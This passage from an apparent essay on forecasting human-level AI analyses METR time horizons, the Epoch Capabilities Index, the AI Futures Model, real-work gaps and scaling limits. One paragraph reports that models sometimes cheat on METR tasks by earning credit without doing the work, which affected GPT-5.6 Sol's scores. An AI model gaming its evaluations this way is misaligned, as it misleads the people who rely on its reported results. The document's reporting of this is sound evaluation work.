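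Suppose a system has an h of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms. The curve gives it an 80% chance of succeeding at a 12-minute task, 50% at a one-hour task and 20% at a five-hour task. Its 50% horizon is therefore one hour and its 80% horizon is 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works on them. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results. Solving a thousand one-hour problems doesn't give a system a thousand-hour horizon, because METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces.

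Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Along the line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. METR (2026) published these doubling times:

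| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A trend line that starts in 2024 shows growth more than twice as fast as one that starts in 2019. Changing the set of tasks also made the recent trend steeper, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new set, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

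Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others, whereas the straight line assumes they are all equal. They used METR's data to estimate how much harder tasks become for AI the longer they take humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

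Some of the growth after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 3.5 minutes, was therefore easier than it looks on METR's chart. But the growth continued when the steps got harder. In METR's January figures, the horizon is 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, which means it doubled about every 3.7 months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

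Most tests are useful for only a year or two. Early models score almost nothing on a hard test, and later ones score almost full marks, so neither result says much about how good they are. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

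score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the same kind of curve as METR's, but it doesn't require timing people. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that were run on both benchmarks.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, should score 17% on it, and GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 93%. These units are arbitrary, and the published index uses a different scale. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers evaluate AI, gives scores on that scale of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

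On the original scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues continued the line for three years and got about 4.4 for October 2028. It is hard to say what a system at 4.4 could do, so they looked at models with both an ECI score and a METR horizon and fitted a conversion:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The fit was close, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). The formula gives a horizon of about 1,900 hours, nearly a working year, for a capability of 4.4. Ho and colleagues gave the horizon as 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks, apparently counting all 168 hours in a week. Such conversions are sensitive to small errors, because an extra 0.1 in capability lengthens the horizon by about 45%.

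The ECI is therefore better for comparing rates of progress than for forecasting dates. No ECI score corresponds to human-level AI, so a forecaster who wants a date has to take a threshold from another source.

### The AI Futures Model

METR's trend line has only time on its horizontal axis, so it can't show what would happen if investment slowed or AI began to do the research. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the same trend but ties it to effective compute, which grows as companies add computers and researchers and as AI does more of the work. It has three stages:

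1. **Coding.** The time horizon grows until AI reaches the level of an Automated Coder, which could replace a leading company's entire coding staff.
2. **Research taste.** AI gets better at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it reaches the level of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).
3. **Takeoff.** The model estimates how long automated researchers take to reach superintelligence.

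AI that speeds up research raises effective compute, which in turn makes AI more capable. Diminishing returns and a limited supply of computers for experiments weaken this loop. An earlier version of the model left out most of their effect, and correcting this was the main reason the median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later.

The modellers also doubt that the horizon will keep doubling at a constant rate. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so they expect the doublings to get faster at some point. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

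With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, the model gave a date of 2029 for the Automated Coder. When he assumed instead that every doubling takes the same amount of time, the date moved to 2034. When he also set that time to about four months, as in recent data, it moved back to 2030. Eli Lifland's settings gave late 2030, which he changed to mid-2032 because he expected the model to contain mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. Both have since moved to earlier dates.

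The model has 33 parameters, and its makers say that many of the values are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight, and criticises the larger one for being extremely sensitive to the time horizon. That criticism should be taken seriously, because one badly estimated input was enough to make the bio anchors date wrong.

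### A worked extrapolation

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at "at least 16 hours". Suppose we want to know when the horizon will reach a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours). The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167/16) = 3.4 for a month, and log₂(2,000/16) = 7.0 for a year

Multiplying by the doubling time gives the wait, and adding the wait to March 2026 gives the date:

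| Doubling time | A working month | A working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 10 months: January 2027 | 20 months: November 2027 |
| 4 months (close to METR's trend since 2023) | 14 months: May 2027 | 28 months: July 2028 |
| 7 months (the trend since 2019) | 24 months: March 2028 | 49 months: April 2030 |

The starting point is uncertain because METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If the true figure is 32 hours, every date in the table moves earlier by one doubling time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, avoids this problem by leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. It extends METR's trend to the same two thresholds and presents the dates as conditional on the trend continuing, not as a forecast.

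The date also depends on the required success rate. Todd put the same model's 80% horizon at about three hours. A working month is 5.8 doublings longer than that, so with a four-month doubling time AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2028, nine months later than in the table.

The date also depends on the choice of threshold, which no measurement can settle. Kokotajlo has cut the horizon he requires from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, which brings his date forward by about five months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or eleven if it doubles every seven months. In December 2025 he wasn't sure whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether one of 100 years would be needed. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter, but exponential growth would get from one to the other in about ten doublings, which take three and a half years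 at four months each or six years at seven months each.

### From long tasks to human-level AI

The table gives dates for software tasks. Turning them into dates for human-level AI requires two assumptions. The first is that **an AI that can complete self-contained software tasks of a given length can also do, about as well as people, whatever else they do at work in that length of time.** The second is that most jobs can be divided into pieces no longer than the chosen threshold. That seems reasonable if the threshold is a year because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, many employees do useful work without staying in a job much longer than that.

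Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that a "1-month AGI", which outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task, would be better than people at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. They specified that their dates were for software only, but added that an AI with such a horizon might be capable in other areas too, because abilities in different areas have tended to rise together.

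Many readers dropped the qualification. In Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, Steve Newman complained that people took the study to predict AGI within five years. The study's prediction began "If these results generalize to real-world software tasks", and it covered only software work. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs.

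The premise could fail in two ways, with very different effects on the date. AI might be much worse at some other kind of work but improve at it just as fast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends, at different levels, in areas such as self-driving and computer use. If the horizon for some job is a hundred times shorter than for software, AI is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a little over two years at four months per doubling. Newman suggests that AI might also improve more slowly at some kinds of work. If the horizon for that job doubled only every two years, closing the same gap would take thirteen years.

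The AI Futures Model starts from a weaker version of the premise, in which coding ability only has to lead to the automation of AI research. That work is much closer to METR's tasks than nursing or management is. The automated researchers would then have to work out how to build AI that can do everything else.

### The case for extrapolating

The length of task that models can complete has doubled almost fifteen times in about seven years, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 16 hours. During that time developers went from models that could barely write a coherent paragraph to agents that work on software for hours, and the trend continued through all the changes of method. Only seven more doublings would bring the task length to a working year. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far, which would take this one to about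 2033, later than any date in the table.

The evidence also comes from more than one chart. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year on a scale built without human task times. METR's data show a similar change at about the same time. Both groups tested many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent samples, but it makes it less likely that the change is due to a quirk of METR's tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), thought the clarity of METR's trend was a sign that it measures something real.

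People who ignored such trends have recently made worse forecasts than those who followed them, as the low forecasts for Cybench and Todd's errors show. When the trends have been wrong, progress has often been faster than they implied. A line Ho and colleagues fitted to data up to September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. By Cotra's account, the long-run trend at the start of 2026 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and METR had already measured at least 16 hours by the spring.

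An extrapolation also commits the forecaster to numbers that others can check. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a four-month doubling time implies 64 hours by November, and a seven-month doubling time implies 35. Someone who says that human-level AI is "decades away" makes no prediction for November. Bio anchors failed, but because Cotra had written down her inputs, critics could find the wrong one and replace it.

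That advantage is smaller now because METR can't reliably distinguish a 35-hour horizon from a 64-hour one with its present tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to build and time, and Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would more or less give up measuring horizons by 2027.

A long, regular trend is not enough on its own to set a date. The AI Futures Project calculated that if the revenue of the leading AI companies kept growing about fourfold a year from $20 billion, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The group gives this extrapolation a little weight, but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

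Still, anyone who rejects the early dates should be able to say where the calculation goes wrong. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, lists three possibilities: AI systems could reach the tests' ceiling without being AGI, progress could slow in 2026 or 2027, or AGI could arrive in the late 2020s. Its author expected a slowdown.

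## Do the tests measure the ability that is being forecast?

METR's time horizon, the measure behind many of the earliest predicted dates, is based on tasks with a clear goal that a computer can score. The forecasts concern whole jobs, and most jobs don't consist of such tasks. If AI does much worse at real work than at test tasks, dates based on the tests are too early. The size of the error depends mainly on whether this gap stays the same as AI improves.

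### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR has acknowledged the problem from the start. When it introduced the measure, it wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that AI systems couldn't yet reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. In the accompanying paper, Kwa and colleagues listed five ways in which their tasks differ from real ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the list, which amounts to this:

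- A program scores every task, so solutions need a fixed format and seldom depend on judgement.
- The AI doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- Few tasks require it to be careful with a limited resource.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the work.
- Nothing much changes unless the AI changes it.

Somebody organising a conference has to deal with all five. She negotiates with speakers, keeps to a budget and can ruin the day with one double booking. The venue may cancel while she is arranging the catering, and people can disagree afterwards about whether the conference went well.

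Kwa and colleagues also gave each task of a minute or longer a "messiness" score based on 16 such factors. On the messier half, no model they tested succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks they should have made this their main result, since those tasks are closer to what software engineers do. But Kwa and colleagues found that success on the messier half had risen about as fast as on the cleaner half. Their data therefore suggest that AI is worse at messy tasks, but don't show that it is improving at them more slowly.

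The human times have a similar limitation, because they come from people who are new to the problem. METR compares these people to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who already knows the project would usually be quicker, so an AI with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in two hours.

Automatic scoring probably makes a large difference too. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a METR study in which four developers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects that they maintain. The changes came from runs of SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real software faults. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code. To correct for their strictness, METR also had them review human changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved 68% of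 those. They would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that had passed the automatic test, some for poor style and others because the code didn't fix the fault.

For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes by automatic scoring and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' judgement. The difference is 2.6 doublings, or ten to eleven months at four months per doubling. Scores based on the maintainers' judgement also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores, which would mean the gap is growing, but METR considers this second result statistically weaker.

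Short tasks outside programming can be harder for AI than long programming tasks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of the OSWorld computer tasks, which took people a median of 112 seconds. People got about 73% right, while the best AI systems of the time got a little over 40%. In a separate comparison, METR found that time horizons for this kind of visual work were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. By the end of 2025, however, the best AI system did almost as well as people on OSWorld, so in at least this case a large gap mostly closed within a short time.

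### How METR timed people

Witkin is even more critical of the human times than of the tasks. Most of the tasks come from a set called HCAST, for which METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its staff's professional contacts. It used 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, about three per task. It paid the engineers $50 to $100 an hour, so slower workers could earn more, although it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly.

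Some models may also have seen the answers. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of HCAST tasks that METR used. Eleven of those 35 contained tasks with published solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from METR's graph about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

Most of these weaknesses affect the horizon's length more than its growth rate. If METR's engineers took twice as long as typical ones at everything, every horizon should be half as long. Each forecast date would then move later by one doubling time, and the doubling time wouldn't change. Three people are too few to establish how long any one task takes, but the resulting errors can't explain growth from two seconds to many hours.

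An error that increases with the length of the task would be more serious. Suppose tasks recorded as taking one hour really take half an hour, and tasks recorded as taking sixteen hours really take two. An AI whose measured horizon grew from one hour to sixteen would seem to have doubled its horizon four times, when it had really doubled it only twice. Memorised solutions could distort the trend in the same way if newer models have memorised more of them. Witkin doesn't show that either happened.

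### Half the time is a low bar

METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and many people on social media were alarmed. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate does not address reliability at all, and that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI. A commenter on his post added that a system that succeeds half the time is very valuable if a person checks the results and keeps the good ones, but the same system would be a disaster if its work went straight to a customer.

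The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 would be very reliable for a user who could recognise the tasks it always completes.

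METR's curve gives an idea of how much a higher standard would delay things. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β, the slope of the curve, is 0.86:

| Required success rate | Longest task | Wait until this reaches 16 hours, if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | none |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 9 months |
| 95% | 31 minutes | 20 months |
| 99% | 4.6 minutes | 31 months |

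The second row is close to the three hours that Todd gives for Mythos Preview. The last two rows are only calculations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the others, since the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. If they do, even Marcus's strictest standard would delay the forecast by only about two and a half years. Marcus doesn't accept this assumption, because he argues that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether those curves will keep going.

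The 50% and 80% horizons can move differently over a few months. In August 2025 METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. That December it gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon had more than doubled, while the 80% horizon had hardly changed. By the following spring the 80% horizon had risen to about three hours, so the small change between August and December did not mean that progress on reliable work had stopped.

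### Measurement at the ceiling

METR can measure a model's horizon only if some of its tasks are too hard for the model, and by early 2026 it was running out of such tasks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because METR has so few very long tasks.

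Models sometimes cheat by finding a way to earn credit for a task without doing it, which adds to the uncertainty. METR searches its runs for suspicious ones, and several people check those and correct the scores. It reported three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* asked why METR hadn't simply added tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days.

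METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the first results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A horizon of 16 hours in March, doubling every four months, would have reached about 45 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. So if the new figure is also for 50% success, the trend on software tasks has continued.

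The models did much worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the result.

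Companies can make faster progress on work that a computer can check, because they improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is much easier in programming and mathematics than in, say, choosing a research topic, where nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in those two subjects, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have.

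METR's judgement tasks can't yet settle whether that is so, because they measure only today's models, and estimating a growth rate takes measurements from at least two points in time. If today's models produced no useful designs, models could keep failing for many more years, or the model after next could succeed.

### The trial with developers

METR has also studied how AI affects real work. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The models they used, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of about an hour on METR's tests. A model could therefore do well on those tests without saving an expert any time.

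The result is now mainly of historical interest, because developers use far better tools. METR started a second trial in August 2025, but many developers declined to take part, or held back some of their tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slight slowdown. In February 2026 METR judged these data unreliable and thought they probably understated the benefit.

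The mistaken belief in the first trial is still a reason to be careful with surveys in which employees of AI companies estimate how much faster AI makes them.

### Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI published data on how often its agents had completed real research tasks of various lengths for its staff. Google DeepMind released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model, and OpenAI updated its data in November. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam, a technology writer and investor, compares these data with the horizons forecasters had expected.

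He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He predicts these 80% horizons with a rule of thumb that links the ECI to METR's results, in which every five points on the index double the horizon. The predictions are 41 times too long for Google and 33 times too long for OpenAI, which implies that they were about six and nine hours. The prediction from the original "AI 2027" scenario is more than 100 times too high.

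Part of this gap was predictable. Naam notes that the "AI 2027" team knew it might be large, and that an expert can do some of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. The factors of 33 and 41 are still well above ten.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, but 15% of the tasks it gets are impossible because they are unclear or the software is broken. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, it must succeed at 94% of the possible ones. Its measured 80% horizon falls from 12 minutes to a little over 2, and its 50% horizon falls only to 40 minutes, although its ability hasn't changed. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such cases and says other reasonable corrections wouldn't change his conclusions much.

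OpenAI's averages also combine very different kinds of work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that run OpenAI's models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

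Data from real use can give longer horizons than tests do. Business Data Solutions' *METR*, an anonymous wiki page and so a weak source, relays Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's tests gave it a 50% horizon of about two hours. Anthropic's records gave 3.5 hours for customers who connect their own software to the model and 19 hours for people using the Claude website. Those people choose tasks they expect to work, and they can split up a long job and correct the model as it goes. OpenAI's researchers also choose what to delegate, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in their choices may explain part of the improvement it measured.

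### A fixed gap or a growing one

If real tasks are always ten times harder for AI than test tasks of the same length, the horizon for real work is 3.3 doublings behind (log₂10). If the horizon doubles every four months, every forecast date moves about 13 months later. Naam's factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 20 months. These delays matter to someone who expects human-level AI in 2028, but they make little difference to the disagreement between people who expect it in 2030 and people who expect it in 2060.

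Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He writes that the horizon at 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or "AI 2027" implied. If that continues, METR's doubling time is too short for real work, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast date won't correct the error.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. Between March and October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve of METR's kind through the two points for each month gives these horizons:

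| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 50% success, real work at OpenAI is only slightly behind METR's pace. At 80% it is hardly improving, as Naam says. The choice between the two has an enormous effect on when AI could do a task that takes a working month (167 hours):

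| Success rate | If the horizon doubles every four months | If it keeps its March–October pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | November 2028 | May 2029 |
| 80% | November 2029 | 2041 |

On METR's tests, with a four-month doubling time, AI would reach the same task length at 50% success in May 2027. Even the earliest date in this table is a year and a half after that.

The date of 2041 depends on very little data. All four of OpenAI's percentages are below 50%, so the curve has to be extended far beyond them to reach 80%. If the figure for March had been 16% instead of 13%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 3 minutes that month instead of 13 minutes, and a doubling time of about three months instead of 19 months. Naam had more data, because OpenAI published monthly figures for tasks of many lengths. But he is describing only four months, and METR's own 80% horizon was nearly flat for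 about as long in 2025 before it rose sharply.

A large gap now seems well established, since the code reviewers and the companies' records both point to one. The evidence that it is growing is much weaker. A forecaster who relies on METR's trend should already add a year or two for real work and give some weight to a much longer delay.

Another year of data from OpenAI would help a great deal in showing whether the gap is constant. If it is, and the horizon on the tests keeps doubling every four months, the 80% horizon inside the company should be over two hours by October 2027, compared with about 25 minutes if the company's horizon continues to double every 19 months. Even noisy measurements could distinguish these two outcomes, provided OpenAI compares similar tasks in both years. The data would still cover only work at an AI company, where the staff know the models unusually well and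 much of the output is code.

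## Will the trends continue?

The companies behind the progress in METR's trend line used more chips, money and electricity every year. Anyone who extends the line to 2028 assumes they will keep increasing these inputs at about the same rate. Progress would also fall behind the line if researchers stopped finding better algorithms, or if companies or governments chose to slow development.

### What has to keep growing

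Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (August 2024) estimated how large a training run could get before a necessary resource ran out. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI a year later, extrapolated the trend in each input and found no single compelling reason for progress to stop before 2030. The table combines the limits in these two studies with newer growth rates, several of them from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, which has results up to November 2026.

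| Input | Recent growth | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest training runs | about 5-fold a year since 2020 | about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030 |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | factory capacity for chip packaging and fast memory |
| Spending on computing | 4-fold a year at Anthropic, 3-fold at OpenAI | the cash that the builders of data centres earn |
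| Electricity for the largest training runs | about 2.1-fold a year | 1 to 5 gigawatts at one site by 2030, 2 to 45 across several |
| Training data | about 2.7-fold a year | good text written by people |
| Algorithms | about 3-fold a year | none stated |

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 2030 limit is 400 times larger, and fivefold growth each year would reach it in the spring of 2029. Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first and thought it would allow between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ operations. The trend would reach the bottom of that range, which is only 40 times the Grok 4 run, in late 2027.

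The supply of chips also limits training runs, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips. *AI in 2030* estimates that the stock grows 2.3-fold a year and the largest runs four- to fivefold, and that one large run used about 2.5% of the stock. In the 2024 study, the best-supplied American company could devote about 26% of the country's AI data-centre capacity to a single run. If a company could use the same share of all the world's chips, which is a generous assumption, training runs would reach that limit between autumn 2028 and the end of 2029. After that they could grow only as fast as the stock, unless they also lasted longer. Many runs already take more than 100 days, and Epoch AI expects them to lengthen more slowly from now on, because companies want to try new methods soon after inventing them.

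Companies have so far found the electricity they needed. In 2024 a leading training run needed 27 megawatts, and by the spring of 2026 a single Amazon data centre that Anthropic uses had about 1.1 gigawatts. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its list of planned sites implies slower growth, from the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, or a doubling about every ten months. Companies may still announce larger sites. But Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. New power stations take three to five years to build, so a company that wants them running by 2030 has to order them by 2027.

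AI companies may run short of money as soon as they run short of power. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI projection from April 2025 that the leading supercomputer of June 2030 will cost $200 billion. Anthropic's spending on computing reached a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. If it quadrupled in each of the next two years, it would pass $600 billion a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a finding from June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. From then on they need lenders or investors to cover the difference, and those lenders and investors will want AI revenue to keep rising as fast as it has.

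A shortage of data looks less urgent. The searchable web holds about 500 trillion words of distinct text and may grow by only 50% by 2030, but developers can also train models on images and video. They can also have models generate their own practice material, as they already do when training models to reason.

Progress in algorithms is the hardest input to forecast. Cotra's bio anchors report missed the threefold growth that has been measured. Epoch AI gives no upper limit for this growth, but cites some evidence that researchers need more and more computing power to find better algorithms. A chip shortage might therefore slow progress in algorithms as well as growth in computing power.

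A rough calculation shows how much a shortage would matter. Suppose computing power grows fourfold a year and algorithms threefold, and the time horizon doubles every four months. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in the two combined always brings the same number of doublings. Seven doublings, from 16 hours to a working year, then take:

| What happens to the inputs | Doubling time | Seven doublings |
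|---|---|---|
| Both keep growing as before | 4 months | 28 months |
| Computing power grows only 2.3-fold a year | 5.1 months | 36 months |
| Computing power stops growing | 9 months | 63 months |

Even if computing power stopped growing, the delay would be only about three years, provided algorithms kept improving. It would be much longer if algorithms stopped improving too.

### Ord's case for a slowdown, and Epoch AI's reply

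Toby Ord expects progress to slow because of rising costs, before any input physically runs out. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models think for longer before they answer. At first, companies could greatly increase reinforcement learning for little extra money because they had spent so little on it. Suppose a company spends 100 units on a model's basic training and 1 on reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100.

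In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (early 2026), Ord estimated that companies could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it cost as much as pre-training, and could afford perhaps another tenfold after that. He therefore expected only a bit of slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought scaling might matter about half as much from then on as people had expected.

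His other argument is that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning well. A company pays for training once, but it pays for that reasoning every time somebody uses the model. Tests that ignore cost can hide this problem, so METR's time horizon might keep rising while each success gets more expensive.

Ord based his estimate of the returns on a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first full reasoning model. On a mathematics contest, 100 times more thinking raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. He treated the second gain as half of the first, so matching the first would require 100 × 100, or 10,000, times more reinforcement learning.

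Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but advises caution about Ord's estimate of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis and there were few points for estimating the slope. A small change in the slope changes the estimate greatly. If 100 times more reinforcement learning adds 33 points, adding 60 points takes about 4,300 times more, less than half of Ord's estimate. In one study, a better training algorithm also more than doubled the slope, though at a much smaller scale.

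Epoch AI's main reply is that any given ability quickly becomes cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to reach 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score and cost roughly a third as much, even though each token was more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, as chips improve and developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones. At that rate, an AI that costs 100 times as much as the worker it could replace would cost the same as the worker in two to three years. Epoch AI warns that small models may be more brittle than their test scores suggest, and that the decline in costs could slow.

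This is a good answer to the claim that costs will persist, but being first is still expensive. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and a company that wants a new ability has to pay the launch price. Recent price changes also support Ord's view. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the cost of renting computing power had risen 30% in four months, after previously falling about 30% a year.

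How much this delays human-level AI depends on the definition. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people, which could happen two or three years after a machine can first do the work at any price.

Ord's prediction hasn't had a real test. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 150 in August 2025 to 166 in September 2026. That is nearly 15 points a year, no slower than before, but Ord had expected little slowing by then. The figures for 2027 will give much stronger evidence of whether he was right.

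### Three curves through the same points

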